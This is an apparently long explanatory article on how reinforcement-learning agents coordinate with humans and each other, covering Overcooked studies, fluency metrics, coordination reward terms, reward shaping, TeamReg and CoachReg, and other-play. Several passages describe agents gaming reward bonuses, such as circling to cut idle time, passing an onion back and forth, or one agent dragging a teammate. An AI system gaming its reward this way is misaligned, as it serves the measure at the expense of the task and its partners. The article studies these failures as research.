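The researchers then paired the agents with university students, 64 percent of whom had no experience of *Overcooked*. The paper is unclear about how many took part. It describes a study with 36 participants, but also says that five of them were in a pilot and the final sample was 31. The version that Biswas and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026 contains both inconsistencies.

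| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive interdependencies | Offers unused | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive interdependencies | Offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The agents left 70 to 98 percent of people's offers unused where cooperation was optional, but 37 to 41 percent where it was required. The account of self-sufficient play would predict this difference.

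Task reward correlated with constructive interdependence at 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that task reward is a reasonable guide to cooperation when cooperation is required but a poor one when it is optional.

The high correlation is less informative than it looks, because counting constructive interdependencies in Forced Coordination is almost the same as counting soups. Each soup requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which makes four passes. At 20 points a soup, the table's averages work out to 3.9 to 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. If every game had kept to this ratio, the correlation would be exactly 1, so individual games must have varied more than the averages do.

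In Counter Circuit, the agents average 0.4 to 0.9 enabling actions per soup, although passing every onion would give at least three. This is the more useful result because the count adds information that the score doesn't contain. Tests like those in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, which leave out kitchens where agents can manage alone, can't show whether the agents would still work with a partner when they don't need one.

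### Whether an unused offer is a fault

Some unused offers are harmless. Even in Forced Coordination, more than a third went unused, and some of these were probably surplus or came too late in the game to become soup.

A person can also perform a trigger without meaning to offer anything. For example, someone holding an onion when a soup is ready has to put it down before fetching a dish, and the measure can't distinguish this from leaving an onion for the agent. Some participants also did not want to cooperate, according to the study's appendix.

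Even a real offer may not be worth taking. Suppose the agent needs an onion, the dispenser is eight steps away and the person has left an onion three steps away. Using that onion saves five steps. But if the agent is carrying a dish to a finished soup, stopping for the onion would delay the soup. A fairer measure would count an offer as missed only if taking it would have saved time. In Overcooked, a researcher could use the map and the cooks' positions to estimate whether it would have.

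Saving time can't explain why HSP and FCP ignored the scripted partner, because they left every onion on the counter and earned nothing. The results with people also suggest that ignoring a partner hurts performance, although less clearly. In Counter Circuit, COLE used the largest share of offers and earned the most, while FCP used the smallest share and earned the least. But COLE may simply be better at cooking with strangers and use more offers for that reason.

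Participants don't seem to have found the agents especially unresponsive. They rated the agents' responsiveness at 3.33 out of 5, a little above neutral. People who are new to the game may not notice that a partner is ignoring their onions, or may not mind as long as the team serves soup.

### Measuring teamwork by timing

Researchers who build robots to work beside people often measure fluency instead, which depends on when each partner is active. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, set out four objective measures of it and linked them to people's own ratings in a user study. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) defines each as a percentage of the total task time:

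- human idle time, when the human is inactive;
- robot idle time, when the robot is inactive;
- concurrent activity, when both are active;
- functional delay, the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's.

These figures are closely related. If a task takes 100 seconds and the human is idle for 20 seconds and the robot for 10, including 5 when both are idle, they are active together for 100 − 20 − 10 + 5 = 75 seconds. *MAD-TN* (2019), a tool for calculating fluency from a model of the task, adds a separate measure, concurrent inactivity, for the time when both are idle.

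Fluency measures can't detect self-sufficient play. Two cooks who each tend their own pot could achieve low idle time and high concurrent activity, which usually count as signs of good teamwork, without ever working together. A pair that passes onions might score worse because the receiver sometimes has to wait. Functional delay comes closest to measuring dependence because it concerns one partner acting after the other, but it doesn't show whether the later action required the earlier one.

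The pace of the partners also affects the result. *Grip-that-there* (2021) compared ways of dividing tasks between a person and a robot. With all but one, concurrent activity was higher when the task required more coordination, although such tasks should involve more waiting. The study suggests this may be because the robot was slower than the person, which left fewer chances to work simultaneously on loosely coupled tasks.

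#### The strategy-matching study

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, measured both fluency and task performance in Overcooked. Their agent, MESH, tries to recognise its partner's strategy and follow the same one. They built it in four steps:

1. They took recordings of pairs of people in five kitchens and reduced each game to a sequence of subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup.
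2. They grouped the pairs whose sequences followed similar patterns, and treated each group as a strategy.
3. They trained one policy for each strategy, with a human proxy that also followed it.
4. During play, MESH checks how well each policy predicts what the person does, giving more weight to recent actions. It lets the policies vote on its next move, and the better predictors have more votes.

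Each of 125 participants played two one-minute rounds in each kitchen, one with MESH and one with an ordinary agent trained with a single human proxy. The table shows where MESH did significantly better.

| Kitchen | More soups served | Less robot idle time | More concurrent activity | Higher fluency rating from participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
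| Asymmetric Advantages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counter Circuit | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordination Ring | No | Yes | No | No |

The robot was less idle in all five kitchens, but the teams served significantly more soup in only two. In Counter Circuit, MESH was busier and the two partners were active at the same time for longer, but the team was no more productive and participants noticed no improvement in fluency. People preferred MESH only in Forced Coordination, and in Coordination Ring they preferred the ordinary agent.

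Zhao and colleagues also questioned their assumption that partners should follow the same strategy. When they paired their policies in simulation, some pairs that shared a strategy did worse than pairs that didn't. A partner who does something different may complement the person's work, so rewarding similarity would not be safe either.

#### What each measure requires

Fluency measures need only a record of when each partner was active, so a researcher can use them on a new task without describing its objects or its goal. The researcher still has to decide what counts as activity. A cook who stands at the counter waiting for an onion is recorded as idle, even though the cook's behaviour depends entirely on the partner.

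Measuring constructive interdependence requires much more information. The designer must write down the preconditions and effects of every relevant action, specify the goal, and record which player handled which object. This is manageable in Overcooked, where cooks handle only onions, dishes and soups. It would be harder in a task where partners help each other by talking, because there is no obvious object to track.

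*Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) notes that researchers have not agreed on one measure of coordination. It combines total task time with idle times and functional delay because task time alone isn't enough. Combining measures is sensible for evaluation, but timing measures are simple enough for an agent to exploit in training. An agent rewarded for reducing its own idle time could walk in circles, and one rewarded for reducing the human's idle time could leave the human more of the work.

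### Adding interdependence to the reward

Biswas and colleagues went on to use their measure as a coordination drive. They retrained agents with three of the four methods, FCP, MEP and HSP, and gave them the reward

r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

where r_teaming is the reward for constructive interdependence. For comparison, they trained agents with the same methods on task reward alone. Training lasted 5 million steps.

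Constructive interdependence rose steadily during training in agents with the added reward, while it hardly changed in agents without it. Task reward stayed comparable. The researchers attribute the usual lack of cooperation to shadowed equilibria, and they expect the added reward to encourage agents to explore joint strategies.

This is direct evidence that a coordination drive can change how agents work without a large loss of task reward. The weight may help explain why the loss was small. If each constructive interdependence is worth one unit before weighting, three passed onions add only 0.9 to the 20 points for a soup. An agent would gain little by giving up soups to pass more onions, but the extra reward could affect which strategy it chooses when two earn about the same.

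The added cooperation also produced no clear gain in task reward. It might still be worthwhile with a human partner whose contributions would otherwise be wasted, but the experiment can't establish this. Biswas and colleagues did not test the retrained agents with people. They call the experiment preliminary and report only training curves, which show how the agents performed with simulated partners during learning.

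A rise in constructive interdependence also doesn't show that the agents had become better at accepting help. A pair of actions counts the same whichever player is the giver, so an agent could increase its reward by putting out more onions for its partner while still ignoring the onions its partner puts out. The tests with people showed that the problem was in receiving help. To find out whether the new reward corrects it, the researchers would need to measure the share of unused offers again. They could begin with the scripted partner, since it requires no recruitment and HSP and FCP produced no soups with it.

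## What a coordination term changes in learning

Biswas and colleagues gave each constructive interdependence a weight of 0.3 in the reward. Other coordination drives use different measures, but most fit the same formula. Let R(π) be the task return that an agent expects from a policy π with a given partner, and let C(π) be the coordination measured between them. The agent learns to maximise

J(π) = R(π) + λ C(π)

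The weight λ is the amount of task reward the agent will give up for one more unit of measured coordination. If λ is zero, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning.

A higher weight has a predictable effect on the best policy. Suppose π₁ is best at weight λ₁, and π₂ is best at a larger weight λ₂. Write R₁ and C₁ for the task return and coordination of π₁, and R₂ and C₂ for those of π₂. Since each policy is the best at its own weight,

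R₁ + λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ + λ₁C₂

R₂ + λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ + λ₂C₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₂ − C₁) ≥ 0, so coordination can't fall as the weight rises. The first line then shows that the task return can't rise.

With a fixed partner, a coordination term can't improve the task return of an agent that has already found the best policy. It can help an agent that would otherwise learn a worse policy, or it can change how an adaptive partner behaves.

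### An extra reward or a term in the loss

Barton and colleagues suggested two ways to use the measure. One is to add it to the agent's reward, so that the agent receives r + λc at each step instead of r. The agent then learns by trial and error which actions increase the measure. The measure can be any number a program can calculate, such as a count of passed onions.

The designer can instead put the measure in the loss and use backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how a small change in each of a network's parameters would affect the loss. Write θ for the parameters, α for the learning rate and ∇ for the direction of steepest increase. Each update is then

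θ ← θ + α (∇R + λ∇C)

With this, the algorithm can compute directly how to change the network to increase coordination, without waiting for the agent to find a better action by chance. But the measure has to vary smoothly with the network's parameters. A count of passed onions doesn't vary smoothly, because a tiny change in the network usually leaves the count the same.

The two methods can also produce different behaviour. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) describes a similar choice for the entropy of an agent's actions. If entropy is part of the return, the agent learns to move to situations where varied actions also earn a high reward. It has no such incentive if entropy only adjusts the policy updates. Likewise, a kitchen agent with a coordination reward could learn to walk to the counter because the human can pass onions there. A loss term that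 compares the partners' actions in each recorded situation would mainly change what the agent does once it is at the counter.

### Two bonuses in the kitchen game

In the kitchen game, relying on the human earns 10 if the human passes and 0 otherwise, while working alone earns 6, so relying is better only when a pass is more than 60 percent likely. Suppose the human passes in half of the rounds and the agent's forecasts are right 55 percent of the time. An agent that relies on the human when it expects a pass and otherwise works alone earns an average of 5.75 a round, 0.25 less than if it always worked alone. A coordination drive has to make up that difference for relying on the human to be worthwhile.

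One possible bonus is the mutual information between the agent's action and the human's. For an agent that follows forecasts with accuracy q, this is

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per round. At 55 percent accuracy it comes to only 0.0072 bits, so the weight must exceed about 35 points per bit before the agent follows its forecasts. Another possible bonus pays a fixed amount b for each successful handover, when the human passes and the agent relies on the pass. The table shows how large each bonus must be at different levels of accuracy.

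| Forecast accuracy | Task reward lost by following | Mutual information (bits) | Weight needed on mutual information | Handover bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | No weight is enough | 2.00 |
| 52% | 0.40 | 0.0012 | 347 | 1.54 |
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.0072 | 35 | 0.91 |
| 58% | 0.10 | 0.0185 | 5.4 | 0.34 |

The mutual information bonus gives the weakest incentive to coordinate where the human is hardest to predict, which is where Barton and colleagues expected agents to stop coordinating. The bonus also does not measure whether the agent uses its forecasts sensibly. An agent that relied on the human only when it expected no pass would earn the same 0.0072 bits, although its task reward would fall to 5.25.

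The handover bonus is more effective at getting the agent to rely on the human, but it can make the agent rely too often. When the agent's predictions are 55 percent accurate, the human passes in 45 percent of the rounds in which the agent expects no pass. If b exceeds 3.33, relying is worth more to the agent even in those rounds than the 6 points it gets from working alone, since 0.45 × 13.33 is 6. The agent then relies in every round and earns 5 points a round from the task, 1 less than by working alone.

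#### When the human responds

The loss may be temporary if the human notices that the agent now collects the onions. Relying on the human in every round beats working alone at any pass rate above 60 percent, so the human doesn't have to become perfectly reliable. If the rate rises to 70 percent after 20 rounds, the pair recovers its loss over the next 20.

With a smaller bonus, the agent follows its forecasts and needs less from the human. It loses only 0.25 a round at first and does better than working alone once the human passes in just over 55 percent of rounds. But it initially relies on the human only half as often, which gives the human less reason to change.

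Once the human passes in more than about 65 percent of rounds, the agent would rely on the human in every round even without a bonus. If the human never responds, an agent with a large bonus loses a point every round they work together. The bonus doesn't help the agent distinguish these cases, because it is the same for a handover whether or not the human is becoming more reliable.

### The coordination threshold

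Barton and colleagues proposed a threshold that the experimenter could adjust, with agents learning to coordinate up to that level. They gave no formula, but one that fits their description is

J(π) = R(π) + λ min(C(π), c)

where c is the threshold. More coordination increases the bonus until C reaches c, and has no further effect.

They predicted that agents with the lowest threshold would do the task at a partner's expense. But in their proposed chase, all three predators would presumably share a reward, as in their earlier experiment, so none could gain by making the others lose. With no coordination bonus, the predators would be ordinary task-trained agents, which earned the highest reward in that experiment.

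They predicted that with the highest threshold, agents would oscillate in response to each other and ignore the task. The kitchen game supports part of this prediction. Suppose a second learning agent plays the human's part, both agents receive the mutual information bonus, and the first can see whether an onion is coming. They do best at the task by passing and relying in every round, for 10 points. But if neither ever varies its action, neither action carries information about the other, and the bonus is zero.

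To earn it, they have to vary what they do. If they pass and rely in a fraction p of rounds, and in the rest the second agent doesn't pass and the first works alone, they earn 6 + 4p from the task. The mutual information is the entropy of that mixture. Their combined reward is highest when

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−4/λ))

| Weight (points per bit) | Rounds with a handover | Task reward per round | Mutual information (bits) |
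|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 94% | 9.76 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 67% | 8.67 | 0.92 |
| 35 | 52% | 8.08 | 1.00 |

A weight of 35 is barely enough to make the agent with poor forecasts follow them. At that weight, two perfectly matched agents do handovers and solo work about equally often and lose almost 2 points a round. They still choose the better way of matching their actions, so they don't ignore the task completely. A threshold of 0.32 bits would limit the loss to 0.24 points compared with having no bonus.

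#### A threshold as a constraint

A designer can also use a threshold as a minimum the agent must meet. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer writes a test for some behaviour and specifies how often it should occur, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training to reach that level. Roy found this more intuitive than setting weights by hand. Training takes longer, but he argues that the designer saves time overall by redesigning the reward less often.

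A minimum level of coordination can be impossible for the agent to meet alone. In the kitchen game, when forecasts are 55 percent accurate, following them gives a handover in 27.5 percent of rounds, and always relying on the human gives one in 50 percent. If the designer requires handovers in 60 percent of rounds and the human keeps passing half the time, no policy can meet the requirement. An algorithm that raises the weight on coordination whenever the agent falls short would keep raising it until the task reward hardly affected what the agent learned.

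### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A small bonus can outweigh the real goal if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that should score goals but receives an extra reward for getting the ball, and can earn more by getting the ball than by scoring. A handover bonus has the same weakness, because two cooks could pass one onion back and forth all game.

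Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives an additional reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns a reward for reaching a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it leaves. Suppose the potential is 5 when an onion lies on the counter and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. Putting the onion down earns 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Picking it up at the next step costs 5, which is worth 4.95 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing from the loop.

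The same cancellation occurs over a whole game. If the game lasts N steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on anything the agent does. The final state s_N does, so the designer sets its potential to zero. Every policy then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this and also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

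#### Shaping with two learners

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learners, proving that potential-based rewards leave the set of equilibria unchanged however many agents receive them. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that no other form of reward can guarantee this in every game. The argument, which *ARMS* (2026) also uses, is that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem once its partners' policies are fixed. If the added reward never changes any agent's best responses, it can't change the equilibria.

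But it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents earn 10 if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Ordinary Q-learners ended up coordinating on the risky route 72 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when they were given potentials that favoured coordination.

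The researchers then gave the highest potential to the state that follows a mismatch. These agents stopped coordinating and took the safe route. They never settled on the mismatch because it isn't an equilibrium. A fourth group received ordinary bonuses of 10 for taking the risky route and 30 for reaching the mismatch, which were not later subtracted. With these bonuses, a mismatch was worth 30, coordination 20 and the safe route 9, and the agents learned to mismatch.

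*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain these results. A Q-learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that has no such rewards but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The potentials therefore work like a first guess about which states are good. A single learner that explores enough will eventually correct a bad guess, but two learners may adapt to each other before correcting it.

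This guarantee also limits what potential-based rewards can do for a coordination drive. They could help two learners find a shadowed equilibrium. But when a human passes half the time and the agent's forecasts are only 55 percent accurate, the agent's best response is to work alone, and potential-based rewards could not change that.

#### Converting a coordination bonus

Coordination bonuses generally don't have the potential-based form. The influence reward depends on the action the agent chose and on how often it chooses the alternatives, and a handover bonus is added at every handover and never subtracted later. Both can change which policy is best.

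In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Gupta and colleagues developed a way to convert almost any bonus into a potential-based form. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the agent receives the bonus as usual during an episode, and the method subtracts the accumulated total at the last step. In two small single-agent environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

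The deduction that cancels a bonus can be large because it has to make up for discounting. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received a hundred steps earlier takes a deduction of about 2.7. The method also requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for passing an onion that ends up in a soup. Crediting that bonus to the moment of the pass would break this rule, since the agent might still have to cook the onion.

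### Fading the weight

A simpler method is to reduce λ to zero during training, as Carroll and colleagues did with their small rewards for handling onions and dishes. By the end, the agent is learning from task reward alone, and the coordination drive has become an aid to exploration that affects the result only through what the agent and its partner learned earlier.

This can help in the earlier version of the kitchen game where the partner is also learning. In that version, the team's reward fell from 6 to 5 if the partner passed an onion that the agent didn't collect, so a partner that the agent seldom relied on learned not to pass. Suppose the partner passes at random half the time and the agent receives a bonus of 3 for each handover. Relying on the partner then earns the agent 6.5 on average, compared with 5.5 for working alone, so the agent learns to rely on it. The partner now earns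 10 by passing and 0 by not passing, so it learns to pass. When the designer removes the bonus, relying still earns the most, so the pair keeps cooperating.

If the partner passes half the time whatever the agent does, the agent goes back to working alone once the bonus falls below 1. Fading the bonus therefore keeps the agent from relying indefinitely on a partner who doesn't respond.

The drawback, as Forbes and colleagues point out, is that the bonus is missing from part of the training. The pair may return to working separately if the designer removes the bonus before the partner has learned to pass, but if it stays too long, the agent trains on the wrong objective for much of the time.

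Human proxies make this harder because they don't adapt during a game, so an agent that trains with one never sees its partner become more reliable in response to its behaviour. By the time the agent works with a person who would adapt, the bonus has faded out and the agent may have gone back to working alone.

### Predictable teammates and shared modes

Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added coordination terms directly to the training objective. They considered convergent cross mapping impractical for this because it needs long records, while their algorithm learns from single steps. Instead, they used two proxies for coordination: whether agents can predict each other, and whether they change their behaviour together.

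They first tested the general idea with two agents that act like the wheels of a vehicle, which moves only if both choose the same direction. In one version, each agent chose left or right. In the other, the second agent chose to agree or disagree with the first, and a built-in rule turned that choice into a direction. The agents learned much faster in this version. If the second agent chooses to disagree, for example, the vehicle stays still whatever the first one does, so the result is easier to learn from.

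#### How TeamReg and CoachReg work

Both methods extend MADDPG, the algorithm that Barton and colleagues used for their predators. In TeamReg, each agent's network has extra outputs that predict its teammates' actions from what the agent itself observes. The objective for agent i is

Jᵢ = Rᵢ − λ₁ Σ Eᵢⱼ − λ₂ Σ Eⱼᵢ

Eᵢⱼ is the average squared error when agent i predicts agent j's action, and the sums run over the teammates j. The first weight rewards an agent for predicting its teammates, and the second rewards it for being predictable to them. If a teammate predicts an acceleration of 0.5 and the agent chooses 0.8, the squared error is 0.09. Training reduces this error by raising the teammate's prediction and lowering the agent's acceleration.

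An agent that always stood still would be perfectly predictable, so low prediction error doesn't prove that one agent's actions depend on another's. Only the task reward discourages standing still.

In CoachReg, each agent has four modes of behaviour, each using a different quarter of the 128 units in the first hidden layer of the agent's network. During training, a network called the coach receives all the agents' observations and chooses one mode for the whole team. The agents learn to choose the same mode from their own observations and to perform well in it. The coach learns to choose modes that earn a high return and that the agents can predict. After training, each agent chooses its own mode without the coach.

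#### Results

The researchers tested both methods in four simulated tasks with continuous movement and infrequent rewards:

- In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding.
- In Bounce, two agents joined by a spring have to position themselves so that a falling ball bounces off the spring towards a target.
- In Compromise, two agents joined by a spring each earn 10 points for reaching their own landmark, which then moves.
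- In Chase, two predators pursue a faster prey that follows fixed rules.

They compared the methods with ordinary MADDPG, a version of MADDPG whose agents share one network, and DDPG, the single-agent counterpart of MADDPG. They also tested each method without its main coordination term, which left agents that predicted teammates but had no reward for being predictable, and agents that had modes but no coach. For every method and task, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and retrained the best one ten times. The table gives the mean return and its standard error.

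| Method | Spread | Bounce | Compromise | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 133 ± 12 | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 19.1 ± 1.2 | 727 ± 87 |
| MADDPG | 159 ± 6 | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 834 ± 80 |
| MADDPG, shared network | 47 ± 8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 19.6 ± 1.5 | 980 ± 64 |
| Prediction only | 183 ± 10 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 946 ± 69 |
| TeamReg | 216 ± 12 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 8.8 ± 0.9 | 917 ± 90 |
| Modes without a coach | 221 ± 11 | 3.7 ± 1.1 | 18.4 ± 1.3 | 722 ± 82 |
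| CoachReg | 210 ± 12 | 7.4 ± 1.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 949 ± 54 |

The strongest evidence that a coordination term can improve performance comes from Compromise, where CoachReg earned far more reward than any other method, including the same agents without a coach. In Spread, however, agents did just as well without the coach, so the separate modes may explain the improvement there. TeamReg clearly beat MADDPG in Spread. Its lead in Bounce is small compared with the standard errors, although Roy and colleagues describe it as significant.

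Neither method clearly helped in Chase, the task most like the one in the 2018 proposal. The predators do best there by moving symmetrically to squeeze the prey into a corner. The CoachReg agents tended to use a single mode and were less synchronised than in the other tasks.

The researchers also trained three attackers to score against a defender and a goalkeeper in a football simulator. Only CoachReg reliably learned to score, averaging a return of 0.088, while TeamReg and the MADDPG baselines stayed between 0.004 and 0.006.

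TeamReg seems to have helped most before the agents learned how to earn rewards. In Spread, the agents' prediction errors began to rise after about 8,000 episodes, when performance started to improve. The researchers explain that the task reward then gave a stronger signal, so the coordination term mattered less, even though nobody had lowered its weight.

#### When predictability caused harm

TeamReg had the lowest return of any method in Compromise, the only task in which the agents had separate rewards. In some training runs, one agent learned to drag its teammate from landmark to landmark, while the teammate hardly pursued its own landmarks. Roy later described the dragged agent as "subservient". Such large differences between the two agents' scores occurred only with TeamReg, and only when λ₂, the weight on being predictable, was high.

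Barton and colleagues had expected agents to play at a partner's expense when they had too little incentive to coordinate, but here agents did so when they had a strong incentive to be predictable. That incentive may not fully explain the result, since agents that only predicted their teammates also did worse than MADDPG.

The choice of weight may have contributed too. Roy and colleagues chose settings from training runs of 15,000 episodes and trained the final agents for 30,000. One agent's dominance produced high returns early on, but the average return fell midway through training, when the other agent discovered its own landmark and began to pull back. A weight chosen from the shorter runs could therefore perform badly in the longer ones. The best value found for λ₂ also varied from 0.0026 in Bounce to 0.56 in Compromise, so a designer can't simply reuse a weight from another task.

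No people took part in these experiments, and both methods train every member of the team. A designer could still train an agent to predict a person, but making the agent predictable to that person would require a model of what the person expects. A coach also could not switch a person between modes.

### Whether a coordination drive ensures good teamwork

Barton and colleagues wrote that making agents optimise coordination "ensures" that they seek only policies that fit well with their partners' actions. A weighted coordination term can't ensure this, because the agent can make up for low coordination with more task reward. In the kitchen game, an agent with 55 percent accuracy and a weight of 20 on mutual information would still work alone in every round.

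A required minimum would rule out that policy, but it would guarantee only that the measure reaches that minimum. For example, an agent that relies on the human exactly when it expects no pass has the same mutual information as one that follows its forecasts. Learning may also fail to find the best policy for the combined objective, just as it can with task reward alone.

The evidence supports only the claim that a coordination term can make useful joint behaviour more likely. CoachReg did this in Compromise and football, and constructive interdependence rose when Biswas and colleagues retrained their agents with an added term. In each case, the term encouraged behaviour that suited the task. But adding a term made little difference in Chase, and TeamReg made the result worse in Compromise.

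Dependence on a partner can also conflict with the 2018 paper's original aim of resisting attack. Roy and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls a teammate could use coordination to influence the agent. If an attacker-controlled partner stops passing onions in the kitchen game, an agent that always relies on the partner earns nothing, while one that works alone still earns 6.

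## Why coordination learned in self-play can fail with strangers

Two agents can completely satisfy a drive to coordinate by using signals that no one else understands. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows how with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. Alice can send the signal "on" or "off" without a penalty. She can also show Bob the pet, for a reward of −3. Either player can end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess gives the pair a reward of 10, and a wrong one gives them −10.

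Agents that learn this game in self-play use the free signals. "On" comes to mean cat in some training runs and dog in others. Either code earns 10. But if Alice comes from one kind of run and Bob from the other, Bob guesses wrong every time and the pair loses 10.

The mutual information between Alice's signal and Bob's guess is one bit whether he is always right or always wrong. A bonus for mutual information would therefore be at its maximum under either code, and measuring mutual information between strangers wouldn't reveal that Bob was guessing wrong. Showing Bob the pet earns only 7, but it works with any partner who can tell a cat from a dog.

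Trained agents develop such codes in much larger games. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints from each other to score up to 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, and the agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

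Self-play agents can fail with strangers even when they have no private codes. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a self-play agent meets only the situations that it and its training partner bring about. A stranger is likely to lead it into unfamiliar situations, where it may play badly.

### A reward for attending to the same thing

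People often coordinate by looking at the same object, which psychologists call joint attention. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, turned this into a coordination drive. Each of their agents has an attention map, a grid of weights that add up to one and determine how much each part of the image counts in the agent's decision. At every step, all the agents receive the additional reward

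r_JA = − Σ JSD(Aⱼ ‖ Aₖ)

where Aⱼ and Aₖ are the maps of agents j and k, and the sum runs over all pairs. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each map with the average M of the two:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ D[P ‖ M] + ½ D[Q ‖ M]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the influence reward. JSD ranges from zero for identical maps to one bit for maps that don't overlap at all. The weight on this reward, β, starts at zero because the maps are mostly noise early in training.

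The attention reward helped agents find joint solutions they would otherwise have missed. In one game, a berry earns 1 point for the agent that collects it, while a stag earns 5 points for each agent but takes both to catch. Agents learned to catch stags with the attention reward, but learned only to collect berries without it. Lee and colleagues suggest that two agents attending to the same stag are more likely to try the right actions at the same moment. But the agents always hunted with the partners they had trained with.

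Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward with strangers in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They designed the Card Alignment Game, in which two agents must pick the same card out of five without talking. Each agent points at cards for seven steps, then privately chooses one at the eighth. The pair scores 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise, so picking at random scores 0.2 on average.

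Agents trained with the attention reward scored perfectly in self-play and at chance in cross-play, exactly like agents trained without it. Benintendi and colleagues varied the reward's weight, β, from 0.0003 to 1, and it made no difference. If both agents always attend to the same card, such as the green one, their attention maps match and the penalty is zero, however large β is. The same holds for any of the five cards, so agents from two separate runs settle on the same one about one time in five.

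### Removing conventions during training

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In each training game, the program picks a symmetry φ at random and applies it to one player's policy. The agents then maximise

E[ R(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

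where R is the task return and the average is over the symmetries. In the pet game, this reverses the partner's code half the time. A private code then earns 10 in half of the games and loses 10 in the rest, for an average of 0, so showing the pet for 7 becomes the best policy.

Other-play works well when one option stands out. Hu and colleagues changed their game of ten levers so that one lever gave a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still gave 1. Two strangers who choose randomly among the nine will match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can identify without an agreement, and other-play agents learned to pull it. Self-play agents settled on one of the others and failed to coordinate with strangers.

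Hu and colleagues applied other-play to Hanabi by shuffling the card colours, which raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, other-play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a published self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee that it would work well with people.

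Relabelling removes only the conventions that depend on the labels. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours does not remove that convention.

In the Card Alignment Game, other-play fails in the opposite way. It removes every convention, so the agents score at chance even with their own training partners. The program shuffles the positions and colours of the cards separately for each agent, so whichever card an agent picks, its partner's choice matches one time in five. Every policy therefore scores 0.2, which leaves the agents nothing to learn. No card stands out as the lever with the lower reward did. An agent also can't learn its partner's preference during the game, because its input shows the cards and whether the final step has come, but not where the partner is pointing.

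#### Training with high entropy

Forkel and colleagues found a way to discourage private codes without listing the symmetries. Many learning algorithms already add a small bonus for entropy, which keeps the agent's actions varied. The researchers made this bonus much larger during training. Afterwards, each agent always took the action to which its policy gave the highest probability.

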